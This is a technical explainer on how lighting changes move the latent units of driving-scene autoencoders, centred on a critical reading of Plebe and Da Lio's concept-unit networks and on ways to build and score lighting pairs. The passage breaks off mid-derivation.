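# Stability of learned driving-scene features under lighting changes, and how structured latent spaces affect it

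## What a change of light does to an image and to a network's internal features

A camera-based driving system passes each image through a neural network. The first part, the encoder, turns the image into a list of numbers called the latent vector. Later parts use this vector to outline cars and lanes or to choose a steering angle. Each entry in the vector is called a unit, or in many papers a neuron. When a cloud covers the sun, the cars and lane markings stay where they were, but the values of the units that represent them often change. How much the values change, what causes the change and whether it does any harm on the road are separate questions.

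A lighting change alters the brightness, colour, direction or sources of the light on a scene while the objects and layout stay the same. For the task of finding cars, light is a nuisance variable, meaning a factor that changes the image but not the correct answer. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, use the term a little more loosely, for details that a modeller does not know or care about and so treats as noise. Whether light is a nuisance variable depends on the task, since a system that has to react to brake lights needs to detect some changes in light.

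### How light becomes pixel values

To a first approximation, a pixel's value is the product of the surface's reflectance (the fraction of incoming light that it sends back, also called albedo) and the light that reaches the surface (the shading). Garces, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Intrinsic Images*, derive the product from the Lambertian assumption, under which a surface scatters light equally in all directions and looks equally bright from every viewpoint. In symbols:

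I = A × S, with S = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos θ₂ + …

Here I is the pixel value, A the reflectance, L₁ the strength of the first light and θ₁ the angle between that light's direction and the perpendicular to the surface. A low sun strikes a flat road at a large angle from the perpendicular, so the road gets less light than it would from the same sun overhead.

A lane marking with reflectance 0.8 on asphalt with reflectance 0.2 would give pixel values of 80 and 20 under light of strength 100, and 8 and 2 under light of strength 10. The difference falls from 60 to 6, but the ratio stays at 4. A filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels, as many early units in an image network roughly do, would therefore respond a tenth as strongly to the same painted edge in the dimmer light, while a filter that used ratios would respond equally in both.

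The ratio is reliable only where both patches receive the same light. If the asphalt lies in half shade, the pixel values are 80 and 10 and the ratio is 8. Using colour partly solves this problem. *Invariant Descriptors for Intrinsic Reflectance Optimization* (2022) uses cross colour ratios, which compare two pixels in two colour channels. Each ratio is red at the first pixel times green at the second, divided by red at the second times green at the first. The strength of the light at each pixel appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The colour of the light also cancels if it is the same at both pixels, but not if one pixel is in sunlight and the other is in a shadow lit only by blue sky.

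A single pixel is not enough to recover a surface's reflectance. A reading of 20 could equally come from asphalt under light of 100 or a lane marking under light of 25, so an encoder has to use the surrounding image to tell them apart.

The camera then alters the product further. Exposure multiplies every value by the same factor. A camera that raises its gain tenfold at dusk turns 8 and 2 back into 80 and 20, which removes much of the lighting change from the network's input, but it also multiplies sensor noise, so an error of 1 becomes 10. Gamma, the curve that compresses bright values before storage, changes the ratio by the same amount in both lights if it is a pure power curve. With the common exponent of 1/2.2, a ratio of 4 becomes about 1.9. Clipping does more damage because it can erase the marking from the image. If the sensor cannot record anything above 50, light of 100 gives 50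 and 20, but light of 250 gives 50 and 50, and no later processing of those two pixels can recover the difference.

Outdoor scenes also break the product itself. Bonneel, Kovacs and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Decompositions for Image Editing*, name its main simplifications: it follows only the last bounce of the light, takes every material to be matte and leaves out fog and smoke. Garces and colleagues add that most methods ignore cast shadows. On a road, the departures look like this:

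- Several light sources add up, each with its own direction and colour. *Reflectance Adaptive Filtering Improves Intrinsic Image Estimation* (2016) assumes white light and concedes that its indoor test photographs often violate the assumption, especially where there are several sources. A street with shop signs and old sodium lamps is no easier.
- Headlights favour whatever is near. If they put light of 100 on close asphalt and light of 10 on a marking further off, the pixels read 20 and 8, and the asphalt is now brighter than the paint.
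- A cast shadow draws an edge where the material does not change. Plain asphalt under light of 100, next to asphalt under light of 25, gives 20 and 5: a ratio of 4, the same as at the edge of a lane marking. *ShadingNet* (2019) treats shadows separately for this reason, since a strong one changes pixel values drastically and can pass for a change in the surface.
- A wet road acts partly as a mirror. The streak under a street lamp depends on the lamp and on the camera's position, and hardly at all on the reflectance of the asphalt.
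- Glare scatters light inside the lens and adds a veil over the picture. A veil of 20 turns 80 and 20 into 100 and 40, a ratio of 2.5; at dusk it turns 8 and 2 into 28 and 22, a ratio of about 1.3.

Brightening and darkening ordinary photographs therefore only roughly imitates a lighting change. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, tested this by training networks with an extra objective that made them group images by lighting. The extra objective improved later image classification when the lighting was ray-traced, which means it was computed by following simulated rays through a virtual house. When the researchers instead edited brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma, the gain was within the variation between repeated runs.

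### Autoencoders and their two loss terms

An autoencoder is the simplest way to train an encoder without labels. *On the Road with 16 Neurons* (Plebe and Da Lio, 2020) describes it as an encoder g, which maps an image x to a latent vector z, and a decoder f, which maps z back to an image. Training adjusts both to make f(g(x)) as close as possible to x. The paper's driving model compresses a 256 by 256 pixel colour image (196,608 numbers) into 128 units. These are too few to copy the image, so training preserves the information that most reduces the error.

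A variational autoencoder replaces the single vector with a probability distribution. For each unit the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a value drawn at random from that bell curve. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, derived the training loss, which has two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + divergence from the prior

The reconstruction error measures how badly the decoder redraws the image. In the usual Gaussian version it is the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction, and *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) discusses the weight that sets this term against the other one. The divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior, a fixed distribution that the designer picks in advance, normally a bell curve with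 mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one unit it equals

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the loss and gives the decoder no information about the image, while a unit with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8. The divergence keeps the latent space orderly. Training moves a unit away from the prior only when this lowers the reconstruction error by more than it raises the divergence.

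Suppose a lane marking covers 2 per cent of a road image, and the light level is 100 in half the frames and 10 in the other half. A decoder that receives the marking's position but not the light level minimizes its squared error by outputting the average values, 44 for paint and 11 for asphalt, which leaves an error of about 105 per pixel. A decoder that receives the light level but omits the marking has an average squared error of about 36 per pixel. In this example, the light level reduces the loss more than the marking does, so a latent vector trained only on reconstruction would be expected to include it.

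Encoders trained in other ways also carry information about lighting. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, by contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of related views together and pushes those of unrelated images apart. They then attached a linear classifier to each block of the network and trained it to identify the lighting condition from that block's values. Accuracy improved over the first three blocks and then fell by nearly half in the last. They guess that the final layers specialise in telling objects apart and lose some of the lighting information in the process.

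### Invariance is not the same as a robust output

An internal value is invariant if it does not change when a nuisance variable changes. The value can be a single unit's activation or a whole latent vector. Output robustness is how well the detection, the segmentation (the labelling of each pixel by object type) or the driving action holds up under the same change. If the whole vector is invariant, any output that later layers compute from it alone is also invariant. However, a steady output does not imply that the vector is steady, and one steady unit does not imply that other units are.

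A toy network with two units, a and b, reports a car whenever a − b is greater than 1. In sunlight, a car gives a = 5 and b = 2. At dusk, the same car gives a = 3 and b = 0. Both units have fallen by 2, so a − b is still 3 and the network reports the car with the same confidence. The change of light has shifted the vector (a, b) in a direction that does not affect the output.

An output can also stay the same because the difference started well above the threshold. If dusk instead gives a = 3.5 and b = 2, the difference falls from 3 to 1.5. The network still reports the car, but it might miss it on a somewhat darker evening. Accuracy doesn't distinguish this case from the previous one, although only this one should worry an engineer. When the difference is already near the threshold, a small drop, such as from 1.1 to 0.9, is enough for the network to miss the car.

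Real networks show the same gap. Plebe and Da Lio's partitioned driving network outlined cars almost as well in poor light or bad weather as in sun, but its car units changed markedly between images of the same scene under different lighting.

Suppose the toy network had a third unit, c, that output 0 for every image, day or night, with or without a car. It would be perfectly invariant to light but useless. Variational autoencoders can produce such units because a unit that stays at the prior adds nothing to the loss. A test of invariance therefore needs a companion test of sensitivity, which measures how strongly a unit responds when its own concept changes in the scene, for instance when a car pulls in ahead or the lane bends.

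Researchers often compare feature vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. *PI-Light* (2026), a method for relighting photographs, includes a small check on DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network. Features of one scene under different light had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.98. When the light stayed the same and the image quality dropped, the similarity fell to 0.90. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a handful of images, and cosine similarity doesn't show which units changed. In a vector of 128 units all equal to 1, one unit can flip to −1 and the similarity is still 0.984. That high similarity would hide an important change if later layers used the flipped unit to find cars. *PixIE* (2026), a method for brightening dark images, notes that each model has its own feature space, so similarity scores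 can be used to follow the trend within one model as images degrade, but not to compare models.

### Concept units, generic units and the light a car needs

Training an ordinary autoencoder gives no unit a particular meaning, so all its units are generic. A concept unit is one trained to carry information about a named thing, such as cars or lane markings. One way to create concept units is to add a second decoder that receives only a few chosen units and is trained to produce a map of the car pixels from them. Its error is added to the loss, which forces those units to carry information about cars. Plebe and Da Lio used this method to reserve 16 of their 128 units for cars and 16 for lanes, leaving 96 generic. A structured latent space is one that ties chosen units or directions to chosen factors of the scene.

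The loss just described requires only that the car units contain the cars. It has no term that penalises lighting information in them, so they may change with the lighting even though the generic units could carry brightness and shadow. If a car unit mixes the position of a car with some of the scene's brightness, the car decoder can subtract the brightness using another unit, just as the toy network subtracted b from a, and still produce the correct car map. Whether concept units change less than generic ones therefore has to be measured.

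Removing all information about light from the latent vector would also be a mistake. When the car ahead brakes, a few dozen pixels turning bright red may be the only immediate change in the scene. The lit lamp is a nuisance when outlining cars, but it may be the most urgent information in the image for the module that sets the speed. Similarly, dusk, fog or a low sun in the windscreen does not change where the lanes run, but it shortens the distance over which the camera is reliable, so a careful driver slows down.

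Zhu and colleagues base their method on a similar view, treating an image as the joint result of scene content and illumination. Human vision appears to estimate the light in a scene and then compensate for it, and they argue from this research that a network may do better if it represents lighting than if it suppresses it. When they trained one eighth of the final representation on lighting, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose from 20.2 to 21.7 per cent. The gain was modest, and the experiment used small training sets and did not involve driving. In another version, they set aside a shared part of the representation for whatever depends on both light and content, such as a truck's shadow on the road.

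## The driving experiment that compared concept units with generic units

Plebe and Da Lio wanted a network that could imagine the next moments of a drive, and they looked at lighting only in passing. When the paper appeared in IEEE Access, they replaced the preprint's subtitle on mental imagery with one on interpretable and manipulable representations. Lighting appears in neither abstract. They compared the units under different lights in a visual check at the end of the preprint. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Cognitively Guided Modeling of Visual Perception in Intelligent Vehicles* (Plebe, 2021), contains the same check and more detail on the data. The check bears directly on whether concept units stay stable, because it shows the concept units and the generic units of one network side by side while the light changes.

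### Three networks and their losses

The first network, Net1, is an ordinary variational autoencoder with 128 generic units. Its encoder has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, followed by two dense layers, in which every input feeds every output. The decoder mirrors the encoder. The thesis gives an input size of 256 by 128 pixels, which is smaller than the size in the preprint.

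An early version of Net1 shows why reconstruction alone was not enough. Plebe trained it without the random sampling step, on a small virtual road she had built in the graphics program Blender. It reproduced the landscape fairly well, but a blue car and a green car almost vanished from the output. Small objects that appear rarely and move quickly contribute little to the average pixel error. The variational version, trained on a richer dataset, kept more of the cars but still missed vehicles in shadow.

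Net2 is the partitioned network introduced earlier, with 16 car units, 16 lane units and 96 generic ones. Its image decoder reads all 128 units, while the car and lane decoders each read only their own 16 and give, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to the concept. The loss is

L = w E_K + λ_V E_V + λ_C E_C + λ_L E_L

where E_K is the divergence from the prior, E_V the error of the redrawn image, E_C the error of the car map and E_L the error of the lane map. The weights λ bring errors of very different size into a similar range. The factor w starts at a small value k₀ and rises towards 1 according to w = 1 − (1 − k₀)κᵇ, where b counts the training batches and κ is a constant below 1. The delay gives the encoder time to learn something before the divergence takes full effect.

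Cars and markings fill few pixels, so a decoder that predicted "no car" everywhere would get most pixels right. Plebe and Da Lio correct for this by weighting concept and non-concept pixels using P, the fourth root of the share of pixels that belong to the concept. If markings cover 2 per cent of the pixels, P is about 0.38, which makes the correction much gentler than using the raw share of 0.02 would.

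The term E_V matters most for lighting. The image decoder receives the concept units (car and lane) along with the generic ones, so storing brightness in a concept unit can lower the loss. For example, if the generic units carry the scene's brightness with some error and one car unit also shifts slightly with brightness, the image decoder can combine both signals to reconstruct the image more accurately. The shift raises E_C only if the car decoder cannot compensate for it, and the divergence is no higher for information in a car unit than for the same information in a generic one.

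Net3 has the same encoder and decoders as Net2, with a small recurrent network (one that processes a sequence in order) added for training. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns two consecutive frames into two latent vectors.
2. The recurrent network computes from these a prediction of the latent vector for the third frame.
3. The three decoders turn each of the three vectors into an image, a car map and a lane map.
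4. The loss adds up the errors of all nine outputs and the divergence.

The model predicts in the latent space, but the loss measures the prediction error only after decoding. No term compares the predicted vector with the vector that the encoder would produce from the third frame, and no term directly penalises a unit for changing quickly. According to the README of *keras ann*, a related code repository, this kind of training is meant to refine the latent representation, while another network handles long-range prediction.

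After training, Plebe and Da Lio discard the recurrent part, so Net3 processes one image at a time, as Net2 does. If Net3's units are steadier, its learned weights must be the reason, because it has no earlier frames to average over.

Plebe chose 16 units per concept after comparing sizes by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, where 1 is perfect. Net2's IoU for cars was 0.6162 with 4 units per concept, 0.7702 with 16, and 0.7814 with 48. She took the smallest size that avoided a severe drop in IoU, partly to leave room for pedestrians and bicycles later.

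### SYNTHIA and the division of its recordings

All the final networks were trained on SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated street scenes. *The SYNTHIA Dataset* (Ros, Sellart and colleagues, 2016) describes a virtual city with four seasons and a lighting engine that produces sun, cloud, dusk and moving shadows. The software labels every pixel automatically. *Cognitive-inspired Perceptual Model for Driving Automation* (Plebe, Rosati Papini and Da Lio) gives the lane-marking labels as one reason for choosing SYNTHIA, since few driving datasets had them.

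The version in the thesis has about 100,000 images, taken at five frames a second. It covers five sets of driving sequences, each with about ten recordings of one track in different traffic, weather, seasons and times of day. Images from different recordings of a track differ in more than lighting. The recordings don't line up exactly, because Ros and colleagues let their virtual car react to pedestrians and cyclists, which alters its path and speed. The winter recordings also have snow on the ground, which changes the surfaces as well as the light.

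Plebe randomly assigned 70 per cent of the video sequences to training, 25 per cent to validation and 5 per cent to testing, with no overlap. Dividing by sequence is much better than dividing by frame, which could put near-identical frames, taken a fifth of a second apart, in both the training and test sets. But recordings of the same track can still end up in both. If a sequence means one complete recording, there are about 50, and the test set holds two or three. Each test recording has nine others from the same track, and a random draw would put about six of those in the training set.

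The test frames therefore probably show streets from the training data, under different light or traffic. A network could learn where the lanes run on a particular street and draw them correctly at dusk even if it could barely detect the paint. Scores from such a test may understate how much darkness would reduce performance on an unfamiliar road.

Two details make the scores even less certain. According to the caption of the preprint's results table, they were computed over all of SYNTHIA, but the thesis presents the same numbers as test scores. If the caption is right, most of the scored frames were training frames. The thesis also gives scores for the chosen learning rate and unit count, 0.7702 for cars and 0.6277 for lanes, which match Net2's final scores to four decimal places. Plebe apparently chose the settings on the same frames that she used for the final result, which would favour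 Net2 a little.

### One scene under four lights

To check the effect of lighting, Plebe and Da Lio took four images of one driving scene in different light and plotted the value of each of the 128 units. They write that, ideally, only the 96 generic units would change.

In Net2, the car and lane units changed visibly with every image. The generic units changed too, with no pattern common to the four images. In Net3, the car and lane units hardly changed, and the generic units changed in only a few places. Plebe considers it safe to conclude that semantic organisation and temporal coherence, imposed together, make the representation more robust.

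The Net2 result rests on one scene, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that reserving units for cars does not guarantee that those units are unaffected by lighting. The favourable result for Net3 needs much more support, because a single scene could be an easy one. Plebe and Da Lio judged the plots by eye and calculated no average change for either group of units.

The images also did not match exactly. The thesis calls their cars and lanes almost identical. The preprint acknowledges that they are not exactly the same and accepts a margin of error for that reason, without specifying its size. If a car is ten pixels further left in the dusk image, a good car unit should change. Some of Net2's change may therefore be a correct response to the scene, and some of Net3's stability may come from a weaker response to small shifts in position.

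The scale of the plots could also mislead, because every panel runs from −2 to 2. Suppose a unit in Net2 has a range of 2 across the dataset and moves by 0.5 when the light changes, while a unit in Net3 has a range of 0.8 and moves by 0.2. The Net3 unit would look much steadier, even though both moved by a quarter of their range.

Net3's car decoder draws the car map from the values of the 16 car units alone and reaches an IoU of 0.7992. It could not reach that score if those units gave the same values for every image.

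The plots reveal little about concept units specifically, because concept and generic units both moved in Net2 and were both steadier in Net3. The visible difference is between the network with temporal training (Net3) and the one without it (Net2), not between the two kinds of unit. Plebe and Da Lio show no such plots for Net1, so a reader cannot check whether Net2's car units moved more or less than units in a network without any concepts. They also trained no network with temporal prediction but without concept units, so Plebe's conclusion that the two ingredients work together has no control.

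### Exchanging concept units between two images

A second test bears more directly on what the concept units contain. Plebe encoded two images with Net3, swapped their car and lane units, and passed each mixed vector of 128 values to the decoders. One output combined the cars and lanes of the first image with the other features of the second, and the other did the reverse. She presents both as artificial but plausible scenes.

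The exchange shows that the image decoder can handle combinations that never occurred together in the data, and that the two concepts can be moved as a block, which was the purpose of keeping them apart. It doesn't show that the block contains no lighting information. If the car units encoded a little of the brightness, the mixed picture might be slightly too bright and still look like a street.

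The same test could address the lighting question with images of one scene at noon and at dusk. Researchers could replace the car and lane units in the dusk vector with those from the noon vector, then measure the brightness of the decoded picture. If the concept units hold no lighting information, the picture should be as dark as the ordinary dusk reconstruction. Any brightening would come from the 32 exchanged units, as long as the cars and lanes were in the same places in both images.

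Plebe also blended pairs of latent vectors in five equal steps, and one scene changed gradually into the other. Her two examples only join sunny frames with sunny frames and poorly lit frames with poorly lit ones, so they don't show what happens between day and night.

### Detection in sunshine and in darkness

If moving units damaged the output, Net2 should lose more accuracy than Net3 when the light is poor. The thesis gives IoU scores for both networks and for two standard segmentation networks, FCN-8 and U-Net. The darkness group also includes bad weather.

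| Network | Cars, sunshine | Cars, darkness | Change | Lanes, sunshine | Lanes, darkness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net2 | 0.7736 | 0.7682 | −0.0054 | 0.6283 | 0.6274 | −0.0009 |
| Net3 | 0.8077 | 0.7943 | −0.0134 | 0.6970 | 0.7116 | +0.0146 |
| FCN-8 | 0.7741 | 0.7450 | −0.0291 | 0.6652 | 0.6385 | −0.0267 |
| U-Net | 0.8351 | 0.7914 | −0.0437 | 0.8128 | 0.7927 | −0.0201 |

Net2 loses the least accuracy on cars, although its car units moved the most in the plots. Net3 loses more than twice as much, and U-Net about eight times as much. The movement of Net2's units evidently did not reduce its accuracy much on these frames. Its car decoder may cancel the shift, as the toy network with units a and b did.

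Net2's score drops only a little in darkness, but Net3 outlines cars better in both groups. In darkness, Net3 is also marginally ahead of U-Net. An engineer choosing a network for night driving would look at the score in the dark before the size of the drop. Net2's small loss may even reflect a limitation. If most of its errors come from the coarse outlines it draws in any light, it has less fine detail to lose in the dark. U-Net passes detail from its early layers straight to its late ones, which helps in sunshine but gives it more detail to lose at night.

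The comparison also doesn't separate lighting from other differences between the groups. Net3 outlines lanes better in the dark group than in the sunny one, but darkness is unlikely to be the cause. The streets or the traffic probably differ too.

For all four networks, the overall car score is consistent with a test set of about 37 per cent sunny frames and 63 per cent dark or bad-weather frames. With only two or three test recordings, the sunny group might consist of a single drive. If so, the gap of 0.008 between the losses of Net2 and Net3 could easily come from the choice of drive or from the random start of training. Plebe reports no spread over repeated runs.

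A fourth network, Net4, provides limited evidence about how later processing performs when it depends entirely on the latent vectors. It receives eight consecutive vectors from Net3's encoder and predicts the next four, which cover 0.8 seconds. Net3's decoders then turn the predictions into images and maps. Car IoU falls from 0.7078 for the first predicted frame to 0.5931 for the fourth. Sunny frames score higher than dark ones for all four predicted frames, by 0.022 on the first and 0.027 on the fourth. The gap is 0.013 when Net3 decodes the current frame.

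The larger gap could mean that small lighting effects in the vectors grow when another network takes those vectors as input, or that traffic in the dark recordings was harder to predict. Plebe and Da Lio trained Net4 only on vectors from Net3. Training a second Net4 on Net2's vectors would help to decide between these explanations, because it would show whether the less steady units make prediction worse under the same conditions.

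### Scores for steadiness over time

Although they put no number on the lighting comparison, Plebe and Da Lio did measure how much the units change from one frame to the next. Their temporal discrepancy, ξ, takes the squared change of a unit between consecutive frames, averages it over the dataset, divides by that unit's variance and then averages over all 128 units:

ξ = average over units of [ mean of (zᵢ − zᵢ′)² / vᵢ ]

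Here zᵢ is the value of unit i in one frame, zᵢ′ is its value in the next, and vᵢ is its variance. A unit that stayed constant within each recording but differed between recordings would score 0. A unit whose values in neighbouring frames were unrelated would score about 2.

The second score, ρ, is the average squared error in predicting each unit of a latent vector from the two preceding vectors. The predictions come from linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum.

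| Network | Temporal discrepancy ξ | Prediction error ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Net1 | 0.299 | 0.186 |
| Net2 | 0.297 | 0.189 |
| Net3 | 0.180 | 0.077 |

Reserving units for cars and lanes made almost no difference to either score. Adding temporal training lowered both. The values of ξ correspond to an average correlation between neighbouring frames of about 0.85 for Net1 and Net2, and 0.91 for Net3.

The improvement in ρ is harder to interpret because the formula does not divide by the variance. If the range of Net3's units were only 64 per cent as wide as that of Net2's, the squared errors would fall from 0.189 to 0.077 without any gain in predictability.

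Neither score measures stability under a change of light. Neighbouring frames nearly always share their lighting, so the difference between noon and dusk hardly affects the numerator of ξ, but it does affect the denominator because the full dataset contains both. A unit that stored only the light level of each recording would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

For example, a unit that depends only on scene content, with a variance of 1 and a mean squared change of 0.30 between frames, has a ξ of 0.30. If we add a light signal that is constant within each recording, varies independently between recordings and has a variance of 0.67, the change between frames is still 0.30, but the variance rises to 1.67 and ξ falls to 0.18. These ξ values are almost exactly those of Net2 and Net3.

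The corresponding lighting score uses two images of the same scene in different light instead of two neighbouring frames. For this unit, it would rise from 0 to 0.80, so the unit would have become much more sensitive to light while its temporal score improved. The four-light plots suggest that this did not happen to Net3's concept units, at least in that scene, but the temporal scores cannot rule it out. The temporal scores also average over all 128 units, so they would not show a difference between the 32 concept units and the 96 generic ones.

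### Why temporal training might help, and why it might not

The case for learning from sequences goes back to an observation about vision. When a car drives past, individual pixels flicker quickly, while the car's position, which causes the flicker, changes smoothly. Slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced in 2002, builds on this by searching for functions of the input that change as little as possible over time. Each output must have a fixed variance, which rules out constants, and the outputs must be uncorrelated, so that they don't all carry the same information. The quantity it minimises is essentially the fraction inside ξ.

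On a road, however, the light often changes more slowly than the traffic. During a short drive at dusk, vehicles enter and leave the picture every few seconds while the brightness stays nearly constant. A method that favoured slowly changing features would be likely to store the brightness and might leave out the cars.

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, found this kind of failure in a simple setting. They trained encoders on videos of a dot moving over a noisy background, using a loss that compared predicted latent vectors with actual ones without reconstructing the image. They tested whether they could read the dot's position from the vectors. The encoders did as well as or better than networks trained by reconstruction when the noise changed at every step, but failed when it stayed fixed throughout the video. A fixed background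 is perfectly predictable and differs from one video to the next, so an encoder can achieve a low loss by storing the background and ignoring the dot.

Lighting in a SYNTHIA recording resembles the fixed noise, but Net3 is trained differently. Its loss compares decoded images and maps, so the car map's error would rise sharply if the car units stopped representing the vehicles. The latent vector must also keep lighting information, because the third image needs the right brightness as well as the right layout. Temporal prediction therefore gives Net3 no evident reason to remove lighting information from the whole latent vector; at most, it could change which units encode it.

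Neighbouring frames could teach a network about light in one way, by showing the same object as its lighting changes. A car that drives out from under a tree, for example, goes from dark to bright within a few frames. SYNTHIA's moving shadows and tunnels provide such changes. If Net3 learned from them, its car units might be much more stable under a passing shadow than between noon and night.

Net3's calmer plots could also have less interesting explanations. Net3 receives far more supervision in each training step, with three car maps and three lane maps compared with Net2's one of each. If the new error terms have weights similar to the old ones, the divergence also has less relative weight, which lets the encoder produce more precise values. Net3 may also have learned to respond smoothly to small movements, because these are the main difference between consecutive frames. The cars and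 lanes differed slightly across the four lighting images, so smoother units would change less between them even if their response to light had not improved.

An ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time, could separate these accounts:

| Training run | What it would show if the concept units were as steady as Net3's |
|---|---|
| Net2 with three frames per step and no prediction | Extra supervision is enough |
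| Net2 with a smaller weight on the divergence | More precise encoding is enough |
| Net3 on recordings without tunnels or strong shadows | Brief changes of light are not needed |
| Net1 with temporal prediction, its generic units compared with Net3's concept units | Reserved concept units are not needed |

The explanation based on small movements can be tested without new training, by rendering the scene again with every object fixed and only the light changed. If Net3 was more stable than Net2 only because it tolerated small movements, its advantage should disappear on those images.

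## Measuring how far a unit moves when only the light changes

A lighting pair is two images of the same scene that differ, as nearly as possible, only in lighting. Plebe and Da Lio compared four images of one scene, which gives six pairs at most, and the cars and lanes in them did not quite match. Although the calculation is short, a reliable measurement needs hundreds of pairs from many scenes, with good evidence that only the light differs within each pair.

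### Sources of lighting pairs

The easiest lighting pair to make is a recorded frame and an edited copy. Gain multiplies every pixel value by a constant, gamma bends the brightness curve, and a contrast edit stretches values away from their average. Every car stays on the same pixels, and the engineer can make the edit as strong as needed. But these edits cannot move a shadow, switch on a street lamp or put reflections on a wet road. At dusk the asphalt darkens and brake lights stay as bright as before, whereas a gain of 0.1 dims both tenfold. A gain that low also destroys detail, because an ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels per colour and only about 26 remain. Asphalt at 20 and a worn lane marking at 24 both end up at 2.

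Pixel edits are still useful as a first test. A unit that moves a long way under a simple change of gain will probably move at dusk too. But a unit can be steady under pixel edits and still react to shadows.

A driving simulator stores the street as three-dimensional objects, so it can draw the same instant under different lighting. In CARLA, an open-source simulator, the user can set the height and direction of the sun along with cloud, rain and fog. To make a pair of images, the user freezes the traffic, saves an image, moves the sun and saves another image from the same camera position. Since automatic exposure offsets part of a lighting change, the simulated camera should adjust its exposure as the car's real camera does.

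SHIFT, a large synthetic dataset generated with CARLA, already covers many times of day. It also varies the weather and traffic density, so two of its images form a lighting pair only if they show the same vehicles in the same places.

Rendering can supply many pairs of images that differ only in lighting. In a virtual house, Zhu and colleagues moved a camera along a fixed path of 102,197 steps and took ten images at each step, one in the default light and nine under other lighting environments. Ten images make 45 pairs, so the path yields about 4.6 million pairs, although neighbouring steps show nearly the same view. The same procedure would work on a virtual street, but a network trained on real photographs may react to the artificial textures as well as to the light.

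Real streets have the most realistic light, but a car cannot meet the same traffic at noon and at midnight. Three collections of repeated drives come closest:

- Oxford RobotCar covers one route through central Oxford about a hundred times over more than a year.
- Dark Zurich contains day, twilight and night images with GPS positions, which allow users to match them by place.
- ACDC matches each image taken at night or in fog, rain or snow with one from roughly the same place in clear daylight. Only the night images come close to being lighting pairs, because rain and snow also change the surfaces.

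Such collections are unusual. Herau, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralSplat*, note that the recording car in a typical driving dataset rarely returns to exactly the same spot. Even repeated drives align only loosely. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a parked car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away covers 90 pixels. If the second drive runs half a metre further to the left, the parked car appears 25 pixels further to the right.

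Generative relighting takes one real photograph and produces a version of it in different light. Herau and colleagues needed such before-and-after pairs to train their model of driving scenes, and they combined two methods with opposite faults. The first, MVInverse, estimates the base colour and orientation of every surface, and a simple shading formula then uses these estimates to redraw the scene for a chosen direction of light. The results are consistent across the car's cameras but look flat, without highlights or detail in the sky. The second, IC-Light, is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in small steps. Its images look realistic, but it treats each camera view separately, so the light in one view may not match the light in the next.

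The combined pipeline works as follows:

1. MVInverse and the shading formula produce the flat reference image.
2. IC-Light begins to remove noise from its own version.
3. At each step, the pipeline splits IC-Light's current estimate into coarse structure and fine texture, and blends the coarse part with that of the reference image.
4. The weight of the reference falls steadily towards zero, so the early steps fix the direction and tone of the light and the later ones fill in detail.

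Herau and colleagues report halos and unnatural glow in the IC-Light images. A halo around a car could move a car unit even if real dusk would not.

| Source | Realism of the light | Alignment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel edits | Low: no new shadows or lamps | Exact | Over pixel values only |
| Simulator | Good, but in an artificial world | Exact if all objects are frozen | Over sun, lamps and weather |
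| Repeated real drives | Highest | Loose, with different traffic | Only the choice of visit |
| Generative relighting | Photographic, with possible artefacts | Close, but small objects may change | Partial |

Simulator pairs are the best starting point for scoring single units, because differences in traffic or camera position can't affect the result. Real drives can then show whether the steadiest units in the simulator are also the steadiest on the road.

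### Checking that only the light changed

How to check an image pair depends on how it was made. A pixel edit leaves the objects in place, but clipping may have erased them. An engineer can detect clipping by counting the pixels at the top and bottom of the brightness range, and should drop any pair in which those pixels cover a car or a road marking.

With each image, a simulator can also save a map of the distance to the nearest surface at every pixel and a map of the type of object there. Both maps should be identical for the two images in a lighting pair. A pair can easily fail this check if the simulation is restarted under new lighting instead of frozen, because the traffic may develop differently, as it did in the recordings of SYNTHIA.

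For repeated drives, people or a laser scanner can mark the vehicles in both images, and the engineer can keep only the pairs whose vehicle outlines largely overlap. Streets without traffic are the simplest choice for testing lane units. Some mismatch will remain, so the engineer also needs control pairs from two drives in the same light. Suppose a unit's mean squared change is 0.10 between two noon drives and 0.25 between noon and dusk. If the effect of the light is unrelated to the effect of the mismatch, their mean squared changes add, and the light accounts for about 0.15.

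A similar control works for generative relighting. The engineer uses the pipeline to relight a photograph with the light it already has, so any movement in the units comes from the pipeline's artefacts. A separate car detector can't reliably check whether relighting has changed the scene itself, because the detector's errors also depend on the light. People should therefore compare a random sample of image pairs by eye, looking closely at distant cars, worn markings and brake lights, which a generator can alter while the picture still looks realistic.

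The engineer cannot use the car map of the network under test as the check, because if the network's decoder misses a car at dusk, they would throw out the pairs on which the network fails.

### A stability score for each unit

Plebe and Da Lio's temporal score becomes a lighting score when the same frame in other light takes the place of the next frame:

s = mean over pairs of (z − z′)² / v

Here z is the unit's value in the first light, z′ is its value in the second, and v is its variance over all the test images in both lights. A lower score means the unit is more stable. Unlike the temporal score, this score is worth keeping separately for each unit.

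A short derivation gives the scale. If the unit has the same mean and the same variance v in both lights, its mean squared change is v + v − 2rv, where r is the correlation between its values in the two lights. Dividing by v gives

s = 2(1 − r), and therefore r = 1 − s/2.

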